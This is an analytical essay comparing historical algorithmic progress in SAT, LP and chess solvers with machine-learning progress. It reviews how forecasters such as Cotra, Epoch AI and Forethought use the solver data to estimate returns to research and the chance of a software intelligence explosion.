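Once every new model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the scores no longer show which model is better. Test sets for solvers also become too easy, but solvers can still be compared by their running times on an easy MIP. Researchers could still retrain each model to a fixed score and compare the computation needed, as Hernandez and Brown did with small image networks, but repeating that with the largest language models would be extremely expensive.

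Machine learning benchmarks now need replacing sooner. Networks took 15 years to reach human-level scores on MNIST (an early image benchmark), seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE (a set of language tests).

Joining many benchmarks into one scale solves part of the problem, but it treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If developers shift effort from one skill to another, the measured pace of progress will depend on which benchmarks are included.

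#### Training data

A solver works only from the problem it is given, but a neural network also depends on its training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as an input alongside compute and algorithms.

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to measure how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed. They averaged each input's contribution over every possible order of the improvements, as in the SAT comparison. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large transformer for images, they attribute 42% of the improvement to algorithms, 44% to compute and 15% to more data. For other pairs of networks, the algorithms' share ranges from 25% to 71%.

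These figures separate out the quantity of data, but not its quality. Ho and colleagues count cleaner training text as algorithmic progress in their estimate. The effect could be large. The developers of the DCLM dataset claim it makes training ten times as efficient, although most of the older web datasets in their comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another.

Compute totals are also too low when developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model's total excludes the operations spent on the larger model, so the small model's algorithms look better than they are. Ho and colleagues removed such models where they could identify them. Stockfish's network benefits in the same way from training on Leela's outputs.

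#### Experiments that need compute

Solver developers can usually test an idea on an ordinary machine, using the same kind of problem that customers solve. Language-model developers may learn little from a small network about how an idea will work in a large one. If researchers had compared transformers and LSTMs only at 10¹⁵ operations, they would have seen a sixfold gain and missed the far larger gain at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas might even look harmful at small scale and still help at large scale.

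If that is common, money for compute also pays for the discovery of algorithms, and a slowdown in spending would slow both. Solver research has a weaker version of this link, since faster hardware speeds up experiments. Tadepalli notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold up progress in machine learning, but his model leaves this out. The number of researchers has also grown quickly, by his estimate about 2.4-fold a year at the leading laboratories, so the algorithms found in this period cannot be credited to compute alone.

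#### Networks that suit the chips

Developers choose network designs partly for how well they run on GPUs. Erdil and Besiroglu note that newer models rely heavily on matrix multiplication and other work that many cores can share. PDHG suits GPUs for the same reason.

Most machine-learning studies count operations, whereas Koch and colleagues timed their solvers in seconds. Counting operations misses improvements that make the same operations run faster. For example, FlashAttention, a technique that speeds up transformers by using a GPU's memory better, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so it adds nothing to the algorithmic factor. In the calculation with price-performance, its benefit would be part of the 3.4-fold remainder, along with the effect of larger budgets.

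Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image network than AlexNet, fell tenfold in about four years. In a public contest to train a network to that standard cheaply, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better algorithms, better use of the hardware and lower cloud prices all contributed to that fall.

Few researchers have tested new machine learning methods at the scale of old machines. Erdil and Besiroglu describe one such test by Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 rebuilt an image-recognition network from 1989. Modern training techniques more than halved its error rate without extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer that he tried in its place, using the same amount of compute, performed poorly.

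## What forecasters have drawn from solver histories

Much of the interest in these histories comes from people who want to forecast AI. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether, if software became good enough to improve itself, each improvement would bring the next one sooner or progress would stall as good ideas ran out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published Grace's survey that year to help answer the question.

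Grace hoped that doubling times would suggest how long an "intelligence explosion" might last. She writes that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, the explosion might take about that long. The size of individual improvements also matters, because a small group that found one big improvement could get far ahead of everyone else. But she warns against treating past rates as forecasts, since superhuman researchers would probably be more productive and attract more investment.

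She also points out that whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the measure, such as a chess engine's speed or its rating. To predict a feedback loop, she suggests measuring research output in the same unit as research input. Running efficiency is a suitable measure when software does the research, because software that needs half as much computation lets its owner run twice as many researchers on the same machines.

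### Halving times as an anchor

Ajeya Cotra used Grace's data in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train such a system, which depends partly on how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed. She started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had found for image recognition and Paul Christiano's summary of the halving times in Grace's survey. She then lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years.

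Her main reason was that the historical figures come from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative system, so any reduction in the computation needed to train one would have to come from work on other problems. Such a system might also need separate advances in, say, vision, language and movement. If each of these areas took a third of the computation, halving the amount for one would reduce the total by only a sixth.

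The adjustment has a large effect. Over 20 years, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 33,000 if it halves every 16 months, but by a factor of 256 if it halves every two and a half years. Cotra was not satisfied with the evidence for either figure. She wrote that there was massive room for judgment about how far to lengthen the halving times, and she expected many readers to choose differently. Grace's survey could not have settled the choice, because its doubling times range from about one year for MIP to as many as 14 years for the SAT competitions.

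Later estimates for language models suggest Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction. A threefold algorithmic gain per year, near the middle of those estimates, implies a halving time of under eight months. However, language models are only a stand-in for the system she had in mind.

### Returns to research

Later forecasters turned to the returns to research, r, because a doubling time does not measure how much work each doubling took. The value of r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

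Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, explains r with a toy model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers. At first the computers can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is:

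| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, slowing case | Months, slowing case | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months, accelerating case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the slowing case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last while the number of researchers only doubles, so it takes 50% longer. Here r is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. In the accelerating case, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, so r is log 2 / log 1.5, or about 1.7. The doublings then come so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop the process first.

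The threshold is r = 1, at which every doubling takes two months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

The toy model is a special case of an equation that economists use for technological progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is efficiency, I is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, λ describes how much extra effort helps at any one time, and r is λ/β. If the software does its own research on fixed hardware, I is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as A rises only if λ is larger than β, which means that r is above 1.

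### Estimates for SAT, linear programming and chess

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software, including these three:

| | Gain in efficiency | Measure of effort | Simple ratio of growth rates | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | doubling every 2 years | authors of papers on SAT | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90% interval) |
| Linear programming | 9-fold in 20 years | authors of papers on LP | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90% interval) |
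| Stockfish | 55% a year | tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 |

If these values applied to self-improving software, each doubling would take 39% less time than the one before with the SAT value, 5% less with the LP value and 16% more with the Stockfish value.

The Stockfish estimate has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the engine's strength since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted rating points into computing time by treating about 99 points as equal to a doubling of computing time. They fitted a version of the equation that allows for random jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted its neural network.

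Their result is a third of the simple ratio of growth rates. Using the simple ratio assumes that all progress comes from growth in effort, but steady effort also produces progress. If the number of tests had not grown while Stockfish kept improving, the ratio would have been infinite.

The Stockfish estimate of r is still too close to the threshold of 1 to show whether r is above or below it. In the fitted equation, r is inversely proportional to the number of rating points gained by doubling the speed. If a doubling added 80 points instead of 99, r would be 1.02.

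For SAT and LP, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for the gain in efficiency, too little to fit the equation in the usual way or to check whether it fits either field's history. They started with very vague assumptions, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and used each field's figure to narrow that range. They concede that the starting assumptions about the pace of progress significantly affect the answer.

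The SAT figure is especially weak because nobody measured a two-year doubling time. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a Moore's law doubling time of two years and the statement in the abstract of the Time Leap Challenge that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. The Time Leap Challenge gave no speed-up factor. If SAT solvers instead improved at the rate Koch and colleagues measured for single-core hardware, doubling every 4.6 years, the simple ratio would fall from 4.17 to 1.8.

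The LP figure comes from a real measurement, but it depends on the period chosen. The growth rates behind the simple ratio imply that the number of LP authors rose by about 7% a year. If it also rose by 7% a year from 1988 to 2004, the period over which Bixby measured a 3,300-fold gain, the ratio for those years would be about 7 instead of 1.5. Because the ratio changes so much within LP, it is hard to apply to other fields.

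### What counts as effort

The measures of effort are the weakest part of these estimates. For SAT and LP, Erdil and colleagues counted researchers whose papers OpenAlex, a database of research publications, assigns to each subject. This count may give an economist who uses LP to plan bus routes the same weight as someone who makes the simplex method faster, and it omits developers at solver companies who publish nothing.

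The simple ratio would be about 5.5 if the number of people improving LP solvers grew by 2% a year, and 0.7 if it grew by 15%. Both growth rates are possible, and they put the ratio on opposite sides of the threshold.

Erdil and colleagues say that their results depend on such choices. They note that for chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower count can grow much faster in a young field because it starts from a low base, and faster growth in effort means a lower r. They also warn that author counts leave out other inputs, including computing power for experiments.

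The Stockfish measure has the opposite problem, because tests per day on Fishtest, the network that tries out proposed changes to the engine, reflect the available computing power as well as the developers' work. Automated researchers on fixed hardware could propose far more changes, but they could not run far more tests unless each test required less computation. The estimate also does not establish causation. The link between tests and progress is statistically significant, but people may run more tests when the engine seems to be improving quickly.

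### How forecasters used the estimates

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are better, and calls the result weak evidence against runaway progress. It still considers an r above 1 very plausible for software, because the medians for the other cases are higher. It describes none of those medians as significantly above 1, although Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for SAT lies entirely above 1. Given how they obtained the SAT figure, Epoch's more cautious description is better.

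Forethought uses the solver estimates only as supporting evidence and gives more weight to image recognition, for which Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of 1.4. Eth and Davidson raise this to between 1 and 4, mainly to allow for new capabilities and improvements made after training, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would be fixed. Both ranges include the threshold, and the adjustments are as large as the differences they are meant to settle.

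They also estimate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, but ask readers to treat this figure with particular caution. They divide the median improvement in Sherry and Thompson's textbook sample, 28% a year, by the growth in US programming jobs and computing degrees, about 7% a year. The 28% is the median for inputs of a billion items. The medians for a million and a thousand items would give an r of about 2 and 0.9.

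*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* turns such ranges into probabilities. It assumes a 60% chance that progress would accelerate once AI systems did all the research. Its simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would. This paper and Eth and Davidson's both rely heavily on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

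All these forecasts also rely on an analogy, because a better LP solver does not increase the number of LP researchers and Stockfish does not write its own successor. The solver records can show how quickly ideas became harder to find in those fields, but the feedback loop is an assumption of the model.

### Old machines and new researchers

Solver histories support the view that software could keep improving without better hardware. New SAT solvers did much better on a 1999 PC than the solvers of that time, and Hippke's experiment suggests that a modern chess engine would likewise beat older ones on a 1994 PC. Researchers took decades to learn how to get this much out of such machines.

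Better software can also reduce the computing time that research needs. If a solver becomes twice as fast, its developers can run twice as many tests on the same machine in the same time. Forethought makes this argument for AI experiments and adds that automated researchers could stop unpromising runs early or learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

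However, the developers of these programs had faster computers for their own experiments, and no study shows what they would have found with slower ones. Epoch AI considers this possible dependence on hardware a reason for caution.

Eth and Davidson also raise the possibility that with each new generation of machines, researchers could use new, easy ideas that were useless at smaller scales. If hardware stayed fixed, no more of these ideas would become useful, and r could fall well below its historical value.

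*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes that computing power has a weight of about two-thirds in AI research and labour about one-third. Doubling the number of researchers on fixed hardware then increases effective research effort by only 26%, so r is divided by three. If the same weights applied to solvers, the LP estimate would fall to 0.36 and the SAT estimate to 1.2. But the weights are an assumption, and r would fall less for research that needs few large experiments.

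The article proposes giving researchers different computing budgets at random and comparing what they achieve. Trying this in SAT solving would be relatively cheap. SATLUTION, the system in which language models rewrote SAT solvers, tested its versions on 800 computing nodes. Rerunning it with the same researchers on 80 nodes, or on 8, would show how much its progress depended on computing power.
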